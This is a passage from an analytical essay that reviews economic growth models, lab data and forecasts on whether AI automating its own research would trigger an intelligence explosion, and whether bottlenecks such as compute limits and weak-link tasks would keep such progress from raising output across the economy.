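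He regards the model as a lower limit on what might happen, because AI systems doing the research could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That is reasonable if the original system can do every part of the research. If it cannot, making it more efficient will not necessarily give it the abilities it lacks.

Tadepalli criticizes the usual model for treating large numbers of researchers as a substitute for talent. That model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative divides research into many tasks and separates progress in capability (the share of tasks that AI can do at all) from progress in efficiency (how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute).

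Efficiency gains alone eventually stop speeding up research. Suppose people must still do 10 percent of the tasks, and extra work on other tasks cannot make up for them. Even with unlimited AI labour and every human researcher working on that 10 percent, research could go at most ten times as fast. If people had to do only 5 percent, the limit would rise to 20 times. Both limits would be higher if extra work on other tasks could partly make up for the human ones.

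Self-improvement also would not run away if AI became more capable but the supply of AI labour stayed fixed. AI could take on more and more tasks, but the same number of AI workers would have to cover them all. Research would keep getting harder, and progress would slow.

In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if efficiency and capability each have a returns ratio above 1. It can accelerate even if people always do some of the research, as long as their share shrinks fast enough.

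Some measures of ability can become infinite without the system being very intelligent. Ord gives the example of the average time between a system's mistakes. A system that gets 99 percent of its tasks right makes a mistake about once in every 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9 percent right makes one in every 1,000. At 100 percent the time between mistakes is infinite, but the system has only become perfect at one kind of task.

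Ord also doubts that unlimited compute would make today's methods good at everything. Much recent progress comes from training AI systems on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Performance might level off in fields without a reliable automatic check.

Chalmers tries to avoid the difficulty by leaving general intelligence out of his argument. He needs only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. Better programmers might build systems that are better at science, even if programming and science require different skills. He says it is an open question how closely these abilities are connected. Abundance would depend on the answer, because an explosion in programming ability would make goods cheaper only if it also helped machines discover materials, run factories or build things.

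## Is AI now speeding up its own development enough?

AI systems already help to build their successors, but this help is probably still too weak to keep progress accelerating while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback from AI to its own development has about 60 percent of the strength needed for this. A plausible change to one of their figures would imply that the feedback is already strong enough.

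### The 15 percent threshold

The feedback passes through three links. More research improves algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to research. Each link has an elasticity, and progress accelerates if the three multiplied together exceed 1:

return to research × effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research > 1

If the product were 0.8, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to a further 0.8 percent, then 0.64 percent, and so on until the effect died out.

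The return to research, which is the returns ratio from the growth models, equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises as the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that this efficiency triples every year. Research effort, measured by AI companies' staff and chips, has also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.

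They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would add the same, since a company could then get twice as much out of its chips. This gives an elasticity of 6.5 in the formula's units.

Nobody has measured how much AI capability raises research productivity, so researchers have calculated how large the effect would have to be. It must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the capability index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise the company's research productivity by that much.

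The real effect seems to be smaller than 15 percent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers, and one found that it slowed them down. In 2026 Anthropic's own staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15 percent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

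The fourfold figure is probably too high. Survey respondents estimated their own productivity, and research also depends on compute for experiments, which faster engineering does not increase. The survey also concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. A broader survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, that would be 2 to 4 percent per point.

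The threshold is just as uncertain as the 9 percent. By another estimate, which covers every stage of AI development, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. But effort may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of the calculation because they do not know how much the companies spend on it.

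They also think each extra point is worth more than it used to be. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can hide such a rise. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent effect would be 19 percent a point, already above the threshold.

Chan, Winter and colleagues write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold". Their group includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this claim, so it is not separate evidence.

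A calculation for one company can also miss part of the feedback, because AI companies learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that a group of companies can pass the threshold even when none of them would pass it alone. Suppose each of two companies turns a 1 percent improvement into a further 0.7 percent for itself and 0.4 percent for its rival. If both improve by 1 percent, each then gains another 1.1 percent, and progress accelerates.

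### If AI did all the research

So far, AI mostly assists human researchers. If it replaced them entirely, whether progress accelerated would depend only on the returns ratio. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* collects estimates of this ratio from several fields.

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
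| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

The figure for computer vision comes from the most relevant data, but its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much cruder. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year divided by the 7 percent annual growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

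These studies leave out new abilities and most improvements that developers make after training a model. Eth and Davidson therefore raise their estimate for AI software to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers got more compute each year and researchers in a software-only explosion would not.

Suppose full automation cut the time for the first doubling of software efficiency to one month. With a ratio of 3, each doubling would take 63 percent as long as the one before, and five doublings would take about ten weeks. With a ratio of 0.7, each doubling would take 35 percent longer, and five would take about ten months. Even with progress slowing in this second case, software would become 32 times as efficient in less than a year.

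In a later paper for Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate a ratio of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They start from a figure for computer vision and make five adjustments to it.

| Step | Ratio after this step |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count the extra ability that efficient training makes possible | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after training | 4 |
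| Stop the growth of compute for experiments | 3 |
| Stop the growth in the size of the computers | 1.7 |
| Allow for ideas becoming harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these adjustments are guesses. In the first, Davidson and Houlden double the ratio, although the machine-learning experiments they trust most suggest multiplying it by 1.7. Using 1.7 instead, with no other changes, would make the final ratio about 1.0, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

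They also simulate what would follow if an AI company replaced each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, but they expect software progress to be only about 8 times as fast at first, because compute for experiments would stay the same and many of the AI researchers would duplicate one another's work. They see about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years would. The result depends heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they call a "massive remaining uncertainty".

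More recent data also give a ratio close to 1. Tadepalli estimates that AI systems become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of research staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency ratio of 1.07. Tadepalli's model also requires AI to take over new kinds of research task quickly enough. Tadepalli measures this with METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the research work that still needed people. The capability ratio is 3.45 after excluding progress that came from extra compute.

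Tadepalli then runs 200,000 simulations, each with slightly different inputs drawn from the published evidence. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one. Most of the uncertainty is about how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations where this happens most slowly, and in 85 percent of the fifth where it happens fastest.

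### Experiments need compute

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute researchers need for training and experiments. If thinking cannot replace these experiments, a shortage of chips would soon limit how much a million AI researchers could do.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits the pace of research, however many researchers there are.

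Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies shifted heavily towards it. The size of that shift implied an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

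But leading models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more compute each year. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation, counting experiments near the size of the leading models instead of total compute. This gave an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more large experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

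Neither result is reliable, because both are based on only 27 observations. Both also assume, for lack of actual figures, that research compute was always a third of training compute, in every company and every year. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant by definition, so the estimate of zero is especially unreliable.

Davidson had already answered an earlier form of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had pointed out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity, and compute and labour mattered equally, unlimited AI labour could make software progress at most about six times as fast as today. This ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1.

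| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible. With unlimited labour, researchers could design better experiments, stop the failures early and learn more from small models. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, so the world can now run far fewer experiments near the size of the largest models than it could ten years ago. Algorithms have kept improving anyway, which is evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size count.

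This is a strong argument against an elasticity of zero, since progress should have slowed if large experiments were essential. It is much weaker evidence against a value such as 0.8, which would allow a large speed-up before the shortage of compute stopped it. Davidson accepts that this could happen. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without new hardware.

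### Some algorithms only help on big computers

Most estimates of software progress assume that a better algorithm brings the same percentage saving on a small computer as on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this is not true of the most important algorithms.

An earlier study had estimated that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The combined gain from all the improvements they tested was only about eightfold, including the change from the older LSTM design to the Transformer design behind today's language models.

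They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extended this trend to the compute used for a typical leading model of 2023 and estimated that switching to an early Transformer gave a 352-fold gain. Developers had also learned to balance model size against the amount of training data, which gave another 3.7-fold gain at that scale.

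By this estimate, the total gain was about 3,360-fold for companies with the largest computers. It might have been about 20-fold for someone who trained only very small models, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

This is a problem for an explosion driven by software alone, because much of the apparent progress in software may have come from building larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough training compute to exploit it. Automated researchers might then discover excellent algorithms but have to wait for new data centres before AI improved further.

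The evidence has limits. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters and extrapolated to models thousands of times larger. They also covered methods only up to 2023, before companies began training models to reason through long problems. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have larger computers every year. If the supply of chips were fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit the chips they had.

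Davidson and Houlden allow for part of the problem by cutting their ratio from 3 to 1.7. They based that cut on computer vision, so the right cut for language models could be quite different. If they had divided the ratio by a number just over a fifth larger, their final ratio of 1.2 would fall below 1.

### Too many researchers at once

Growth models usually assume that quadrupling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor whether there are a thousand researchers or a trillion. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

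Trammell argues that at any moment there is a limit to how many researchers can do useful work together. Better tools for dividing up and combining their work, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents, raise this limit. If such tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but won't make it keep rising.

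AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because new copies start with everything the original knows and can share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to greatly increase the number of researchers who can work together, but a one-time increase does not remove the limit. He still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion, partly because AI researchers could also become more intelligent and more varied in how they think. Nobody has yet measured how quickly the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

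Adding researchers also does little to shorten training runs, which can last three months or more for leading models. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to train models faster. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain to use on making the model more capable. But Ord expects the time between generations to reach a minimum eventually, and Burtsev shows that no amount of extra research effort can overcome that limit.

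### What the laboratories report

AI companies have the best data on these questions and have begun to publish some of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, and that engineers were adding about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since AI can write long programs that achieve little.

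Anthropic's evidence about judgement is more relevant, because choosing what to try next is one of the harder parts of research to automate. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. According to a later Anthropic report cited by Chan and colleagues, AI working with only high-level human supervision did 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

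OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents finish a research task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the figure was 46 percent in October, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices.

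The 46 percent success rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and someone has to notice and repair the failures, so it does not measure how much faster research goes. Even if AI did 46 percent of all research work instantly, research would go less than twice as fast, because people would still have to do the rest.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in the organization.

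The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements can be true. AI could be doing a lot of useful research while the remaining problems get harder at the same rate, which would keep progress steady.

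For the same reason, the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether the feedback has passed its threshold. Burtsev points out that a company can advance quickly by hiring more people and buying more chips, even if its AI contributes little. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, because outsiders cannot confidently estimate the feedback without those figures.

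### When will AI do the research?

Forecasts have moved towards earlier dates but still vary widely. In a survey METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software progress, would become three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave it 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

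The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster change. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company.

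The researcher Ege Erdil is much more doubtful. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. That is lower than the AI Futures Project's probability, even though his forecast covers an extra year. His median date for full automation is 2040.

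Part of the disagreement is about the second premise of the argument for abundance, that machines will do the research that improves them. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace even the best researchers within about a year. Erdil's date for full automation implies that people will still do essential work for more than a decade. OpenAI's figures fit either view, since a success rate that doubles in seven months could keep rising or stall at the hardest tasks.

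They also differ on the third premise, that each round of improvement makes the next one fast enough for progress to accelerate. Progress would have to speed up sharply within months to get from automated AI researchers in 2027 to AI that beats experts at almost everything before 2028. Forethought reports that in 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that an explosion driven by software alone could continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If they are right, automated researchers would soon need more chips to continue, and the pace would again depend on how fast people can build factories and power plants.

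## Would runaway progress in AI raise output everywhere?

AI could become vastly better at improving itself without making bread, houses or nursing care much cheaper. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the gap to disagreement about how far the slowest parts of an economy hold back the rest.

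### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why orchestras and theatres were always short of money. A string quartet still takes four players as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, but a factory worker now produces many times as much in an hour. When factories raise wages, orchestras have to pay more too, or their musicians will find other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it helps explain why childcare, teaching and nursing have also become relatively expensive.

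The same process can slow growth. Suppose 50 workers make factory goods, 50 provide care, and people always want equal amounts of the two. If factories become ten times as productive, 9 workers can make the goods and 91 can provide care, so people get about 82 percent more of both. Another tenfold improvement adds only 9 percent, because nearly everyone already works in care. Output can never exceed twice its original level, however productive the factories become.

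Computers have followed this pattern so far. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) observes that computers can invert matrices at great speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes the published version, in which Jones estimates that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. But its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not raise the long-run growth rate of the US economy either, although growth might have slowed without them.

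All of these inventions took over some tasks and left the rest to people. They are weaker evidence about machines that could do everything.

### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the cost disease to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They describe production as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over from people. Tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth even when machines do most of the others. But if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas, growth can become explosive.

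Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Kremer developed the idea in his 1993 O-ring theory. As Conversable Economist explains, the theory is named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986 when one of these cheap parts failed.

A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, design and construction, with half of the workers on each. Let *D* and *C* be the amounts of design and construction, both starting at 1. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, output is

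*Y* = 1/(0.5/*D* + 0.5/*C*)

Suppose AI makes design unlimited. The term 0.5/*D* falls to zero, which leaves *Y* = 2*C*. If the designers stop working, *C* stays at 1 and output only doubles. If they all move to construction and are as productive as the people already there, *C* rises to 2 and output quadruples.

The next table extends the example to an economy with many equally important tasks.

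| Share of tasks that machines do without limit | Output if freed workers stop working | Output if freed workers take on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

The weak-links argument against abundance is therefore much weaker when people do a twentieth of the work than when they still do half, where it is strong. The last column is optimistic because skill at design may not carry over to bricklaying.

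In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this reasoning to the United States. Software makes up about 2 percent of the economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. They then suppose that AI does all mental work without limit, and that this work accounts for a third of output. At an elasticity of 0.3, the value they prefer, output rises by less than a fifth. At 0.5 it rises by half, and at 0.75 it more than triples.

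These figures assume that the freed workers do nothing else. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would still be only about 48 percent, even with unlimited intelligence.

Jones and Tonetti find historical support for weak links. They estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Improving machines at the tasks they already did would have added little. But nobody recorded which tasks machines did each year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate this, which they call a "heroic measurement". They calculate that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If ChatGPT's figures for automation are twice the true ones, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

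They also simulate two futures. In one, machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business as a whole. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Like business as a whole | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start, in 2020 | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 9.6% a year by 2040 |
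| If machines can eventually do everything | Explosive growth after 2100 | Infinite income by about 2060 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year |

In the slower simulation, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would have been with steady 2 percent growth. For about 75 years, nobody could tell whether some tasks could never be automated, because growth would look the same either way.

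The faster simulation's early dates have already proved wrong, since American growth has been well below 4.2 percent in most years since 2020, but it could still describe a later period. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives the growth rate in the fastest scenario as 13 percent by 2040 but predicts at least 30 percent by then, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones expects. It accepts that weak links limit growth but disputes how long they will last.

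### Feedback between industries

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a much more dramatic conclusion. Their model connects several kinds of research through two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better AI software helps engineers design better chips. Those chips can run more AI, which improves both software and chips. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and the extra income pays for more computers and more research.

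Neither loop needs any single technology to improve itself fast enough to run away. Software research might slow down if it relied only on its own progress, but speed up if better chips and more money also fed into it.

A simplified version of their condition for an explosion uses two quantities for each field: *f*, the share of its research tasks that AI does, and *β*, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 2, research effort has to grow by 2 percent for every 1 percent improvement in the technology to keep the pace of improvement steady. *β* is 1 divided by the returns ratio in the earlier growth models.

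Suppose the supply of AI labour rises by 1 percent. If there are no bottlenecks, this adds *f* percent to research effort, which eventually improves the technology by *f*/*β* percent. The supply of AI labour depends in turn on the efficiency of software, the efficiency of hardware and the amount that people spend on computing. Growth explodes if the original 1 percent leads to a further rise of more than 1 percent:

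*f*<sub>software</sub>/*β*<sub>software</sub> + *f*<sub>hardware</sub>/*β*<sub>hardware</sub> + *m* > 1

Here *m* is the economic loop, or the percentage by which the extra output increases spending on computing.

Davidson and colleagues put *β* at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the general research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy. The hardware figure fits the history of Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips grew by about 7 percent a year and chip density by 35 percent, a ratio of 0.2.

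If AI does the same share *f* of the work everywhere, including the production of goods, *m* is about *f* + 1.5*f*/3.1, or roughly 1.5*f*. The first term is AI's direct contribution to production, and the second comes from general research. The 1.5 in the second term allows for the extra buildings and equipment that a more productive economy can afford, assuming their owners receive a third of all income.

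| Where AI does part of the work | Condition for an explosion | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | *f* > 1 | Even 100% only reaches the threshold |
| Hardware research only | 5*f* > 1 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6*f* > 1 | 17% |
| All sectors | 7.5*f* > 1 | 13% |

These thresholds are surprisingly low, mostly because *β* for hardware is only 0.2. If it were 1, AI would have to do 50 percent of software and hardware research, rather than 17 percent. The 0.2 figure may be too low. Computers helped engineers design chips throughout the period, so some of the progress that seems to come from human research came from better design tools. Counting that help would make chip improvements look harder to find. Chips may also become harder to improve as they approach physical limits.

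An economy could also pass the threshold and take centuries to show it. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the time to a mathematical singularity, using the exponent *p* from the equation for self-improvement and the starting growth rate *g*:

time = 1/((*p* − 1)*g*)

In the computer-industry simulation, *p* is 2.06 and *g* is 4.2 percent, so the formula gives about 23 years. Weak links lengthen this to about 40 years in the full model. If *p* were 1.05 and growth started at 2 percent, the formula would give 1,000 years.

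Davidson and colleagues report a much shorter time. In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The left side of the condition is then about 1 + 0.05 × 6.5, or 1.3, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The time is short partly because they use recent trends in AI, which has been improving far faster than the economy has grown.

The six-year result rests on the large assumption that software research is already fully automated at the start. It also depends on how much unlimited AI can raise production. Suppose AI does 5 percent of the tasks in making goods and the supply of AI labour grows a millionfold. Without bottlenecks, output doubles, because 1,000,000<sup>0.05</sup> is about 2. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises by only about 5 percent, and more AI labour would add little further.

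According to Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes on new tasks fast enough. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, output is limited to 4 when people do half of the tasks and to 16 when they do a quarter. If people's share halved every year and freed workers moved to the remaining tasks, the limit would quadruple every year. There would always be a bottleneck, but output could keep growing extremely fast. The growth rate would keep rising only if each halving came sooner than the last.

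The remaining tasks might also be the hardest to automate. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Cutting the share of tasks left from 50 to 25 percent might mean automating more office work, while cutting it from 4 to 2 percent might mean automating the work of nurses and electricians. Automating many of those jobs would take capable robots, whose numbers may grow much more slowly than copies of software.

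The two models are more alike than their main results suggest. Even in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the feedback from automation to new ideas is just below the level that would cause explosive growth. If a few tasks always need people but their share keeps shrinking towards zero, growth would approach 19 percent a year, though only after a very long time. The models differ mainly on how fast people's share of the work will fall, which neither can settle.

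### Narrow and broad abilities

AI could also improve quickly at AI research and slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. AI needs only narrow capabilities to speed up its own development. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a few companies while output elsewhere grew at its usual pace.

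Suppose the efficiency of AI software grows by 10 percent a month, and each 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.5 percent to broad ability. Broad ability then grows by 5 percent a month. If efficiency growth doubles to 20 percent a month but each 1 percent gain adds only 0.25 percent, broad ability still grows by 5 percent a month.

Computers can check many improvements to algorithms, but they can't check whether someone has managed a difficult employee well, and AI may have little data on such work to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They imagine AI solving old problems in mathematics and finding new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier work remains slow.

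The separation might not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover a method that lets AI learn from very few examples and keep learning on the job. AI could then pick up many of the skills it lacked, so an explosion in narrow capabilities could lead to a broad one. This would happen only if such a method exists and AI research skills are enough to find it.

The economic loop also doesn't need the whole economy to grow. An AI company can use higher sales to buy more chips, improve its AI and raise its sales again. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still fund most of their spending. The loop could keep AI improving for some time before national statistics showed much change.

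### When computation gets cheaper

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), the economist John Quiggin considered what would happen if computers became a thousand times more powerful over twenty years. They might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, in which case computing would become a trivial part of the economy and growth would depend on everything else. Alternatively, digital technology might keep replacing older methods, as it had in photography and music, and each industry it entered would start to improve as fast as computers.

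The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is the percentage increase in the amount people buy when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose the price halves. If the elasticity is 0.5, people buy 41 percent more computation but spend 29 percent less on it, so computing's share of the economy shrinks. If the elasticity is 1.5, they buy almost three times as much and spend 41 percent more, so its share grows.

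That share matters because an industry's contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its productivity growth. If computing makes up 2 percent of the economy and improves by 40 percent a year, it adds 0.8 percentage points to growth. With a 20 percent share it would add 8 points, and with a 0.2 percent share only 0.08. Growth stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge.

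Quiggin gave communications as an example of what can happen when an industry becomes digital: its rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent around 1990. But he waited six weeks for a printed copy of Kurzweil's book from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to come by steamship. He could have downloaded shelves full of other books in minutes.

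Quiggin thought in 2005 that the elasticity was slightly above 1. Introducing a repost of *The singularity and the knife-edge* in November 2026, he wrote that the elasticity had been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy had stayed broadly constant (Quiggin 2026). He thought that either super-intelligent agents might take over the economy, or AI might transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave others largely unchanged. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", citing evidence that spending on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, had stopped rising. He added that nobody could tell for sure.

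Sales of AI chips seem to suggest the opposite, but they are a weaker test of demand than what data centres' customers eventually spend on AI. Each year the price of computation falls by about a third and buyers acquire about 2.5 times as much of it, which would imply an elasticity of about 2.3. However, most of these buyers are building data centres for customers they expect to have later.

The elasticity could also change as AI improves. In 2005 a cheaper computer could do the same jobs for less money. A more capable AI system can do jobs that no computer could do before, so people may buy more of it even at the same price. Decades of nearly constant spending on information technology are therefore only a rough guide to spending on AI that could replace most workers.

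### Signs of an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed several tests of whether an explosion in economic growth was approaching. If computers can easily replace other inputs, productivity should grow faster and faster, and owners of machines and other capital should receive a rising share of income. If demand for computing is strong enough, people should spend a larger share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest. Most of the tests were negative. In the positive ones, the trends were so slow that, by his extrapolation, a singularity was roughly a century or more away.

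| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | No | US output grew faster than 3.5% in only one year between 2005 and 2024 |
| Spending shifts towards goods that get cheaper fastest | No | Spending on AI chips is growing by about 70% a year, largely in advance of demand |
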